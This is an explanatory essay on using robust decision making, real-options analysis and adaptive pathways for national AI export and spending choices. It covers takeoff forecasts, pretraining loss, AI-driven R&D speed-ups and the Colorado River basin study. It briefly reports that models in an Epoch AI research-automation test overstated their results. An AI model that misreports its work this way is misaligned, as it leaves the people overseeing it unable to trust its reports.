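# Robust decision-making, real options and adaptive pathways in national AI strategy

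## What choice do governments face, and why is the uncertainty called deep?

Robust decision making, real-options analysis and adaptive policy pathways are families of methods for making large, hard-to-reverse choices without a forecast that everyone trusts. Military planners, investors and flood engineers developed them for problems such as which forces to build, whether to open a mine and how high to raise a sea wall. National AI strategy is a newer candidate for these methods, and it poses the same difficulty because governments have to make expensive commitments before they have the facts that would justify them.

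A government whose companies make advanced AI must decide how much of the technology to sell abroad, to whom and on what conditions. It must also decide how much to spend on staying at the frontier, the level of the most capable current models. Most writing on the subject is about the United States, because American companies design the most capable AI chips.

Washington has been divided for years over whether the Gulf states should have advanced chips at all. In November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced an agreement to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of them to Qatar (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term American officials now use instead of AI.) Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, drew on dozens of interviews with officials, companies and academics and found three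 positions on exports. Supporters of control would keep the best chips and models within a small group of close allies, which would exclude India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Supporters of diffusion would sell fast and widely. A middle group would use access as leverage, for example by asking buyers to guard the technology against theft or to distance themselves from the Chinese supplier Huawei. Such bargaining takes time, and Microsoft complained about its long wait for licences to supply its Emirati partner G42, even after G42 had reportedly removed its Huawei equipment.

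Four instruments do most of the work:

- Chip controls require a licence to ship advanced chips to certain countries, and a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) covers renting them from afar as well.
- Model controls restrict the transfer of a model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities.
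- Export promotion puts the state behind sales, as in the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), an executive order that offers federal support to packages of chips, data centres, models and applications.
- Finance abroad means loans, guarantees, equity stakes and political risk insurance for foreign buyers and projects; the US Export-Import Bank, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*, may lend up to $135 billion and had about $34 billion outstanding.

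The spending half of the choice gets less attention. In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, Webster (2025) put federal spending on AI research and development at $3.3 billion for fiscal year 2025, compared with $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. An all-out national push would cost far more, and Webster thinks it could mean cutting back or even scrapping a new fighter aircraft or attack submarine.

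### Adoption first or frontier first

An adoption-first strategy puts the spread of a country's AI technology abroad ahead of its lead at the frontier. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), published by the policy research institute RAND, makes a case for the thinking behind this strategy. According to the paper, national security circles picture a sprint to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work, and expect somebody to win it within a few years. The paper argues that the United States is preparing for the wrong race and should prepare for "an AI diffusion marathon".

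"Diffusion" has two meanings here, and they call for different budgets. The first is the spread of AI through a country's own economy. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that a country with this aim would train a broad base of ordinary engineers, while a country trying to be first would deepen its pool of top experts. The second is the spread of a country's AI abroad, where the goal is to win customers. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, wanted most of the world to run on American chips, models and applications, and told an event covered in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) that "the metric is market share". David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", said that an American share of, say, 80% in five years would mean "we won", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says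 US must outcompete China in technology innovation*.

A frontier-first strategy gives priority to having and protecting the most capable AI over spreading it abroad. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, sets out this strategy clearly. Anthropic divides the competition with China into four fronts: the intelligence of the models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political resilience. It calls intelligence the most important. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tighten chip controls and stop Chinese laboratories from copying American models, but that the opportunity may not last.

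These are priorities, and hardly anyone holds only one. The 2025 executive order commits the United States both to leading at the frontier and to having its technology adopted worldwide. Anthropic supports export promotion and dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. The two strategies conflict when a sale would help a rival, and the standard example is selling American chips to China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called such sales self-defeating even for someone who cares only about market share, because the chips improve the Chinese models that compete for the same customers. According to Axios, Krishnan answered that the sales take revenue from Huawei and so slow its technological development.

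The dispute rests on a disagreement about cause and effect. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours spreading American AI abroad, expects the country that wins world markets to reinvest the revenue in better algorithms and more computing power, and so to take the lead at the frontier. Anthropic expects the country with the most advanced models to win the customers. Both could be partly true, but that doesn't help a minister decide on a particular shipment. Advocates on both sides also have a financial interest, since Anthropic sells frontier models and chipmakers and their investors profit from exports.

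### Why the speed of progress divides them

Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level, such as matching people at most cognitive work. Takeoff is the transition from roughly that level to far more capable AI, and it is fast if it takes months and slow if it takes many years. AI could reach the first level late and still take off fast.

A fast takeoff favours the frontier-first strategy, while a slow one favours the adoption-first strategy. Suppose one country leads by twelve months. If takeoff lasts six months, the leader completes it before the follower begins, and for a time the leader alone holds whatever power the new systems confer. Delaying the rival by even a few months is then worth a great deal, and a larger share of the cloud market in five years is worth little. If takeoff lasts fifteen years, the follower is a year behind at each stage but has similar tools,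 so the advantage goes to whichever country has put the tools to use in more firms, hospitals and armies. Meanwhile, the losses from restricting exports accumulate each year. Winter-Levy found that expectations about pace often separate advocates of control from advocates of diffusion.

In a reply to Anthropic, ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding argues that if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, chip controls have smaller benefits and their side effects matter more, chiefly that they push China to build its own chip industry. Ding cites more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies that spread slowly, including electricity, which took decades to change armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Anthropic, by contrast, expects a new military capability to reach the field "in weeks, not years". The history is good evidence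 about how long organisations take to absorb a tool, but weaker evidence about takeoff, because electricity did not do research to improve itself. Ding grants that AI which improves itself could break the pattern.

Present events are no easier to interpret. In August 2025 Sacks declared that the predictions of a rapid takeoff were wrong, because the leading models were clustering around similar scores (Fortune, 2025). In the full post, which the blog Marginal Revolution reproduced in *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he added that companies kept overtaking one another, which should be impossible once one of them has taken off. That is a sound reason to think no takeoff had yet happened, but it is weak evidence about the following years, and Sacks allowed that the situation could change. By May 2026 Anthropic was describing a "period of great acceleration". Its evidence included a model that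 had helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

Besides the speed of AI progress, governments don't know how long a lead at the frontier would last. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the American ones by smuggling chips, using data centres in third countries and training their models on the outputs of American models. If copying stays that easy, the country that paid to develop the frontier models may not benefit even from a fast takeoff. China's intentions are also uncertain. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman sort the possibilities into eight worlds along three axes, one of which is China's intentions.

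### Known odds and deep uncertainty

An insurer does not know which houses will burn next year, but it can work out the odds from records of many houses, set a premium, and expect other insurers to reach a similar figure. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight called this "risk" and kept the word "uncertainty" for cases where the odds cannot be measured.

Deep uncertainty is a modern concept related to Knight's second category. Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, defines it as a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how likely different futures are or how actions lead to results. A government can therefore face deep uncertainty when two ministries are each quite sure of their odds but disagree with each other. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes.

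The uncertainty about AI exports is deep on every count. Ding and Anthropic differ by years on when AI will change the balance of power. Krishnan and Amodei disagree about how actions lead to results, in this case what selling chips to China does, and they would still disagree if they accepted the same timeline. As for values, someone has to decide how much lost revenue, or how much offence to a friendly government, an extra month of lead is worth. There are no records like the insurer's, because nobody has yet observed a takeoff from start to finish.

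Many analysts still assign a probability to fast takeoff, but difficulty arises when a government relies on that estimate.

### Predicting first or proposing first

In the usual approach to policy analysis, called predict-then-act, governments settle on one forecast, or one agreed set of probabilities, and choose the policy that is best under it. Lempert and Miro say in *Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty (DMDU)* that this works well when uncertainties are small. A toy case with invented scores shows where it goes wrong when they are large. In this case, a mixed strategy might sell chips widely but hold back the newest ones, while still putting some money towards the frontier.

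| Strategy | Score if takeoff is slow | Score if takeoff is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption-first | 10 | 2 |
| Frontier-first | 3 | 9 |
| Mixed | 6 | 5 |

If *p* is the probability of a fast takeoff, the expected scores are 10 − 8*p* for adoption-first, 3 + 6*p* for frontier-first and 6 − *p* for the mixed strategy. Adoption-first has the highest expected score when *p* is below one half, and frontier-first does when *p* is above one half.

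One known failure of predict-then-act is deadlock. A trade ministry that puts *p* at 10% and a defence ministry that puts it at 80% will each do the sum correctly and reach opposite conclusions. They will then argue over *p*, and neither has the evidence to persuade the other. Lempert warns that competing analyses can add to gridlock in this way. The other failure is overconfidence. If the trade ministry's 10% becomes the official figure, the government commits to adoption-first. If takeoff then proves fast, the country scores 2 and has nothing prepared. Lempert uses the term "misplaced concreteness" for treating an estimate as firmer than it is and so being blind to surprise.

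The mixed strategy never has the highest expected score, whatever the value of *p*, so an analyst who maximises expected score will never recommend it. But its worst result is 5, while the others can fall to 2 or 3. A strategy is called robust if it does acceptably well over a wide range of futures, even if it is best in none. Choosing a robust strategy can mean accepting a lower average score. If the true probability were 10%, the mixed strategy would average more than three points less than the best alternative.

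Lempert's alternative reverses the order. Analysts start with a proposed strategy, test it against many futures to find those in which it fails, revise it to address those failures, and test it again. If the plan were to let a Gulf state buy chips for a very large data centre, they would look for conditions under which the sale turns out badly. Winter-Levy reports that supporters of control worry that the host state's agents could steal model weights, or that its government could seize the site when a breakthrough seems near. The revised plan might deliver the chips in stages and require stronger security before each stage. The two ministries could both accept that plan while still disagreeing about *p*. If they couldn't, they would at least know which disagreements mattered to the decision.

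### Three methods and where they came from

Robust decision making grew out of defence planning at RAND, where the computer scientist Steve Bankes wanted to know how imperfect computer models could help prepare for the next war rather than the last one. Analysts run a model thousands or even millions of times to find the futures in which a proposed strategy fails, then look for strategies that work in most of them.

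Real-options analysis comes from investment theory. In the late 1970s, Stewart Myers and other economists began applying ideas about pricing stock options to factories, mines and other physical projects. A real option is the ability, but not the obligation, to take, delay, expand or abandon a costly action after learning more. Real-options analysis estimates what that ability is worth.

Adaptive policy pathways come from British and Dutch flood planning, notably the Thames Estuary 2100 plan for London and the Delta Programme in the Netherlands. Planners there could not know how fast the sea would rise. Planners who use this approach set out a sequence of policies in advance. They also choose which measurements to watch, called signposts, and the values at which to move from one policy to the next, called triggers.

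## How well can the speed of AI progress be forecast?

Robust decision making, real options and adaptive pathways all take more work than acting on a forecast, so a government should first ask whether a forecast would be good enough. A rough one might be. In the toy case above, the best strategy changes when the probability of a fast takeoff passes one half, so a ministry only needs to know whether the probability is above or below that. The recent record is poor even by that standard. Within four years, American export policy has drawn support from one forecast that overestimated the speed of AI progress and another that underestimated it.

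### Two forecasts that missed

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many people came to think that superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at all cognitive tasks, was only a few years away. The Brookings commentary *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (2026) traces both the tightening of chip controls in 2023 and the "diffusion rule" of January 2025 to that belief. The diffusion rule, which the Trump administration repealed in May 2025, limited chip exports to much of the world. The reasoning was that if a blockade could delay China for a few years, American firms would reach superintelligence first and the United States would gain a permanent advantage.

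Four years after ChatGPT, no company has released such a system. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the staff of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Forecasters have made such errors since the field began. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years.

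Brookings then made the opposite mistake. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to license sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best. Jake Sullivan called the decision "nuts", but Brookings defended it in February 2026. It argued that strict controls make sense if superintelligence is close and only the best American chips can produce it, but that scaling (training larger models on more data with more computing power) seemed to have "hit a wall". It added that the leading models had become hard to tell apart, and that the Chinese company Zhipu had built a model with similar coding abilities using only Chinese chips. Brookings concluded that strict controls would achieve little and would shut American suppliers out of the top of the world's biggest chip market.

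Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* traces the idea that AI progress had hit a wall to headlines in autumn 2024 about poor returns from larger training runs, and to GPT-4.5, which disappointed many people when OpenAI released it in February 2025. Capability scores did not support the idea. The best model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 156.2 in early February 2026 and 158.6 in March. In a longer comparison of four measures, Epoch AI found that progress on three of them had sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The exception was a coding test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools.

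Brookings was partly right about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further to solve problems and behave as an assistant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining had improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that nearly all the company's progress in that period came from the later training. So Brookings mistook a pause in pretraining for a pause in AI progress. The pause in pretraining was also ending, because the trend that analysts later drew through OpenAI's figures changed slope in February 2026, the month of the commentary.

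Chinese firms built strong models while the chip export controls were in force, which is a reason to doubt the controls at any speed of AI progress. But if a country sells chips because progress has stopped, the buyers can keep using them after it resumes.

### What falling loss does and doesn't measure

The figures behind that bend come from Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies use log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, as a common measure of progress. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The analyst gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability that it assigned to "chocolate". Over a test text of *N* tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the loss is

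*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(token given the tokens before it)

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss *L* (lower is better) was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The geometric mean of the probabilities each model assigned to the correct next token is e^(−*L*), or about 37%, 40% and 47%. These steps are modest, and nobody could have told from them which one would bring new mathematics.

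OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on the same held-out sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the results for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. In the best fit using two straight lines, loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend show loss falling four to ten times as fast, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

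The forecast depends heavily on which trend line continues. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, reports that Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss falls to roughly 0.68 to 0.70, and that OpenAI's unreleased November model is already at 0.732. OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the new rate, but in almost a year and a half at the old one.

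A forecaster choosing between the lines has to know why the trend bent. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) attributes the bend to a backlog at OpenAI, which failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line should flatten, because the backlog can be used only once. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, because OpenAI's test sample is small and the company changed how it divides text into tokens partway through the series.

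Anthropic's loss was 0.279 for three successive models in 2024 and early 2025, then fell to 0.250 in April 2026 and to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, on a different test text. METR sees a faster fall in Anthropic's data too, though it is less distinct. This makes it less likely that the faster fall at OpenAI is purely an artefact, but it doesn't rule out a backlog.

Even a perfect forecast of loss would not be a forecast of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and Anthropic scores models on its own version of Epoch AI's index. The figures that 机器之心 gives for four OpenAI models show the problem:

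| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3 the score rose by 22 points while loss barely changed, and GPT-4.5 had the best loss of the four models but a lower score than o1 or o3. In 2026 loss began to fall much faster, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows a matching acceleration. METR's researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use longer answers, so benchmark scores can rise without much change in loss, and that OpenAI's relative reliance on lower loss and better use of longer answers has varied over time. An analyst tracking only loss would have missed the gains of 2024 and might exaggerate those of 2026.

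Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each, which is less than outsiders had assumed. Better algorithms have raised capability more than bigger training runs have, and Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any one run. If so, a rival with fewer chips could follow closely once it learned the methods. But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Chip controls may therefore slow a rival's research toward its next model even if they do little to stop it from training one good model.

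It is also unclear what the better methods consist of. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of old and new recipes and old and new data. They found that between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-millionth of Kaplan's figure, so the relative contributions of data and design could be quite different at the frontier.

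### Can AI speed up its own development?

A fast takeoff would most likely begin with AI doing AI research, and Epoch AI has tested how well models can do it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a task in which a model has to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the model had never seen. The human technique has an AI teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best of them achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. The models also overstated their results.

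This is some of the best evidence against an imminent takeoff, because it covers a whole research project, from the idea to the result. But it is limited to a single technique and an early version of the test. AI can also speed up research a good deal without inventing anything, by writing the code, running the experiments and building the datasets while people supply the ideas.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up research and engineering vary widely. METR (2026) cites self-reported productivity gains of around four times, from Anthropic's documentation for its model Mythos Preview, and around two times, from a study of its own, but repeats both sources' warnings against relying on them. Anthropic also reported that staff were adding eight times as much code, which doesn't mean they were doing eight times as much research. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* puts the engineering speed-up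 at OpenAI and Anthropic at only about 1.6 times. METR (2026) sought firmer evidence from a controlled trial, but so many developers refused to work without AI, probably those it helped most, that the results became unreliable.

The closest look from outside is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR see internal evidence and then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. Much of it had several plausible readings in any case. METR estimated that research at Anthropic had accelerated over the past year and that AI itself accounted for 80% of the acceleration, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, who disputes the second figure. Tadepalli uses a simple model:

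progress in software ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI. If AI doubles the labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by about 46%. But a company whose researchers get more done also has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. When Tadepalli counts that compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. This matters for export policy because chip controls can slow research more when it depends more on compute.

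nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, questions whether AI assistance is the cause at all. OpenAI's capability scores began to climb about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistance for the first change, because the AI agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic may simply have reached the same improvement a year later. Two single jumps at different companies would be much less alarming than one process that keeps gaining speed.

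Even if METR is right that AI is already speeding up research, the speed of takeoff would still depend on how that effect changes as models improve. Better AI makes research faster, but each further improvement is also harder to find, and today's rate of progress doesn't show which effect will be stronger. As an invented example, suppose the first doubling of AI's efficiency takes six months and each later doubling takes *k* times as long as the one before. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain, then take 6 × (1 − *k*¹⁰)/(1 − *k*) months. That is nineteen months if *k* is 0.7 and eight years if *k* is 1.1. The two cases are identical through the first doubling, and the second takes 4.2 months in one and 6.6 in the other. To tell them apart by then, an observer would have to detect a difference of ten weeks in data as noisy as METR's.

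Part of today's progress may also stop in a software-only takeoff. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some new algorithms help very little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. Their benefits have grown because companies kept buying chips. If AI research sped up much faster than chip factories could expand, this source of growth would shrink. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, but his guess depends on how companies measure their algorithms, and he asks them to publish the data needed to check it.

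*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities that matter to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The pace of progress depends partly on what companies decide, so forecasters now have to predict whether the companies' recent restraint will last. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, and OpenAI has proposed limits that each developer would cross only after meeting safety milestones.

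### Dates, takeoff and national power

Published forecasts mostly concern dates. Digg reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Demis Hassabis, who leads the company, expected AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. A simple model by Thomas Kwa, published in METR's *Notes* in February 2026, projects that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Academic researchers have been more cautious. A 2023 survey of 2,778 of them by Katja Grace and colleagues gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The same group's survey a year earlier had given 2060.

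Some of this spread comes from different definitions, and the survey is old for such a fast-moving field. But its median forecast moved by thirteen years in a single year, which is a reason not to base a ten-year policy on any such forecast. Legg and Hassabis know more about the frontier than almost anyone, but they work for the same company and are hardly independent of each other.

Two officials could agree on every date and still disagree about exports because one expects a fast takeoff and the other a slow one. Epoch AI's test and METR's work at Anthropic provide evidence about takeoff speed, while loss curves and capability scores mainly help forecast dates. Even if the officials also agreed about takeoff, they might differ, as Ding and Anthropic do, over how soon armies and industries could use the resulting AI. The late-2026 measurements provide little evidence on that question because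 they all concern what happens inside AI companies.

A March 2025 brief from the International Center for Law and Economics shows how the arrival date of transformative AI, meaning AI that remakes the economy, can by itself reverse the case for a policy. It argues that chip controls help if transformative AI is two to three years away but can backfire if it is a decade away. The side effect that Ding fears, a Chinese chip industry built in response, would produce such a reversal because it takes years to appear, while the controls hurt China at once. The United States gets most of the benefit and little of the harm in the first two or three years, but after ten, China may have that industry and American firms will have lost the customers who paid for their research.

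A government would have trouble applying this logic because the forecast date for AGI keeps moving. Two to three years from March 2025 meant 2027 or 2028, while Hassabis's two to three years, counted from October 2026, mean 2028 or 2029. If officials renewed strict controls each year because AGI was always about two years off, they could end up keeping them for a decade, long enough to do harm, according to the brief. If they dropped the controls after the first missed date, they might do so just before AGI arrived.

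Forecasting works better over short periods. According to nostalgebraist, each leading company's capability scores have risen in a fairly straight line apart from one bend, so a guess about the models of the next six months will usually be close. Predict-then-act is therefore a reasonable way to decide on a licence that officials will review within that time, but a poor way to decide on a large data centre in the Gulf, which will operate for many years and whose value to either side depends on takeoff and on how quickly armies adopt AI. An analyst can still put a probability on a fast takeoff, and may find it useful, but if one ministry puts that probability above 50% and another puts it below, the evidence of late 2026 gives them no strong reason to converge.

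## How does robust decision making compare strategies?

Robust decision making lets two ministries that disagree about the speed of AI takeoff compare strategies, because it leaves the likelihood of each failure until last. One of the most extensive uses of the method is the 2012 Colorado River Basin Study, which the US Bureau of Reclamation, which helps manage the river, carried out with the seven states that share it.

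The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people and 4.5 million acres of farmland. A 1922 compact divides 15 million acre-feet of water a year between the upper and lower states, and a 1944 treaty gives Mexico another 1.5 million. (An acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot.) Demand is growing, and climate models give different estimates of how much water the river will carry.

### From four lists to 23,508 futures

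The parties to the decision begin by filling in four lists, known as XLRM after their initials.

| List | What goes in it | Colorado study |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainties (X) | What the parties can't control or predict | River flow, demand for water, reservoir operations |
| Levers (L) | What they can do | Save water in cities and on farms, reuse wastewater, desalinate |
| Relations (R) | How the first two lists produce results | A simulation of the river and 12 reservoirs, month by month from 2012 to 2060 |
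| Measures (M) | What counts as doing well | Flow from the upper to the lower states, the level of Lake Mead, and others |

For chip exports, the speed of takeoff would go in the first row and licence conditions in the second. The last row deserves long debate, because the analysis can't show that a strategy fails a test if the test was left out. On the Colorado, the analysts focused on two tests. The flow from the upper to the lower states had to average at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year over any ten years, and the surface of Lake Mead had to stay above 1,000 feet.

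The analysts then combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two assumptions about reservoir operations to make 23,508 futures. Some of the flow sequences came from historical records, some from evidence about the ancient climate and some from climate models. The analysts first tested a strategy of carrying on as before.

Nobody expected any single run to be right. Researchers at RAND had argued over this use of models since 1982, when sceptics challenged the colleagues who built its combat simulations to predict the Falklands War while the British task force was still sailing to the islands. The modellers declined, saying that the simulations were meant to give insight. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody trusted. In robust decision making, an analyst can get useful insight from an unreliable model by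 running it under thousands of different assumptions to learn which of them a plan depends on.

### Regret and the rules for choosing

A raw score can mislead, since 5 is a poor result in a future where 10 was possible and an excellent one where nothing could have done better. Analysts therefore often use regret, which for a strategy *s* in a future *f* is

regret(*s*, *f*) = (best result that any available strategy attains in *f*) − (result of *s* in *f*)

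In the toy case of the three export strategies, the best available score is 10 if takeoff is slow and 9 if it is fast. The regrets are as follows.

| Strategy | Regret if slow | Regret if fast | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption-first | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Frontier-first | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Mixed | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the strategy with the smallest worst-case regret, which here is the mixed strategy. Another rule is to set a minimum standard and choose the strategy that meets it in the widest range of futures. If the standard is a score of 5, the mixed strategy meets it in both futures and each of the others meets it in one. If the standard is 7, the mixed strategy meets it in neither. Whether the mixed strategy is robust therefore depends on whether 5 is good enough, which people have to judge for themselves.

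Savage's rule has a different weakness, which is that adding a strategy it rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose somebody adds a fourth strategy, a crash programme that scores −5 if takeoff is slow and 20 if it is fast. Its worst-case regret is 15, so the rule rejects it. But its 20 raises the best attainable score in the fast future, and the worst-case regrets of the other three become 18 for adoption-first, 11 for frontier-first and 15 for the mixed strategy. Frontier-first now wins, although its scores and those of the mixed strategy haven't changed. An official who wants a particular answer could get it by adding options to the list.

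Practitioners often combine the two rules by counting the futures in which a strategy's regret stays below some limit. This still compares the strategy with the best option in each future, but gives less weight to the single worst case. Since the rules can rank the same strategies differently, the parties should agree on one before they see the results.

### Finding the conditions for failure

A list of several thousand failed runs is no use to a state governor. Scenario discovery is the search for a few conditions that separate the futures in which a strategy fails from those in which it succeeds. The usual algorithm, the patient rule induction method, starts with a box that contains every run. It repeatedly peels a thin slice off one side, choosing the slice whose removal most raises the share of failures among the runs that remain. The sides of the final box are conditions such as "average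 flow below 15 million acre-feet". Two measures describe how good the box is:

coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all runs inside the box

EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial, uses 882 runs, of which 89 are cases of interest. The first box contains 45 runs, all of them cases of interest, so its density is 100%. Its coverage is only 51% because the other 44 cases lie outside it. A box around all 882 runs would have 100% coverage but 10% density. The analyst has to choose a box between these extremes and keep it simple. The tutorial's box limits six variables at once, which is more than most people can keep in mind during a meeting.

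A density of 80% means that the strategy failed in 80% of the runs the analyst chose to put in that region, not that it has an 80% chance of failing in the real world.

On the Colorado River, analysts found that two conditions were enough to describe the danger to the lower states. If management of the river did not change, Lake Mead was at risk when the long-run flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and the river also went through an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million. The analysts then worked out what weather would produce such flows. In the climate projections, all of which were at least 2°F warmer, these flows occurred when rain and snow amounted to less than 105% of the historical average, so the basin could run short even with slightly more precipitation than in the past.

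### What the study changed on the Colorado

Once the parties knew how the existing strategy failed, they assembled four packages of new measures. One prioritized reliable supply and another the environment. The third included every measure from those two, and the fourth included only the measures they shared. The analysts simulated a manager who checks reservoir levels and recent river flow every year and starts the next measure when they fall below preset triggers.

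In futures with a declining river, the reliability package and the combined package left Lake Mead critically low in the fewest years. They cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. The environmental package protected the lake less well but cost between $4.75 billion and $5.25 billion. Robust decision making does not settle this sort of choice. Its main output, according to Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues (2019) in *Air Force Capability Development Planning*, is a set of trade-off curves rather than a single answer.

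In follow-up work for RAND, Bloom measured a strategy's regret as the gap between the water it supplied and the water Lake Mead needed to stay at 1,000 feet. Regret was high for changing nothing in dry futures and for building everything in wet ones. Strategies that adjusted over time performed more evenly across futures, but they still built too little in the driest and too much in the wettest, because a few dry years look much the same whether or not a long decline has begun. Bloom also simulated a planner who in 2012 gives a 50% chance to a declining river, 25% to a severely declining one and 25% to everything else. In a future where the severe decline is happening, the planner has ruled out "everything else" by 2040 but still isn't sure which of the two declines it is.

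The study affected decisions. It helped states with competing claims on the same water agree on what threatened them, and the measures with the least regret went ahead. No one knows whether the basin is better off as a result, because that depends on what the states would have built without the study, and only one of the 23,508 futures will happen. The analysts also found many futures in which none of the four packages would be enough. Bloom calculated that if the chance of a severe decline is around 30%, the basin probably needs more drastic changes, such as new ways of pricing and trading water.

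### A stockpile of weapons

The application closest to national security deals with bombs and missiles launched from aircraft. An air force has to decide years ahead how many of each type to hold, without knowing which wars it will fight. In the American process that Loeb (2005) examined, planners predicted demand from a few war scenarios and didn't treat cost as an integral factor, so they couldn't easily see what an extra dollar would buy across different wars.

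In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, a study for the Pentagon, Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016) put a simple, fast model that assigns weapons to targets inside a program that generates twenty-year series of military campaigns. They tested alternative stockpiles against many thousands of these series and found one strategy that performed well across a wide range of them. Its success depended partly on the mix of weapons and partly on the rule for restocking after each campaign. Testing each stockpile against one war at a time would have missed the rule's effect, because restocking only matters if there is a second war. An export strategy is also a series of decisions, so the rule for what happens after the first shipment may matter as much as the size of that shipment.

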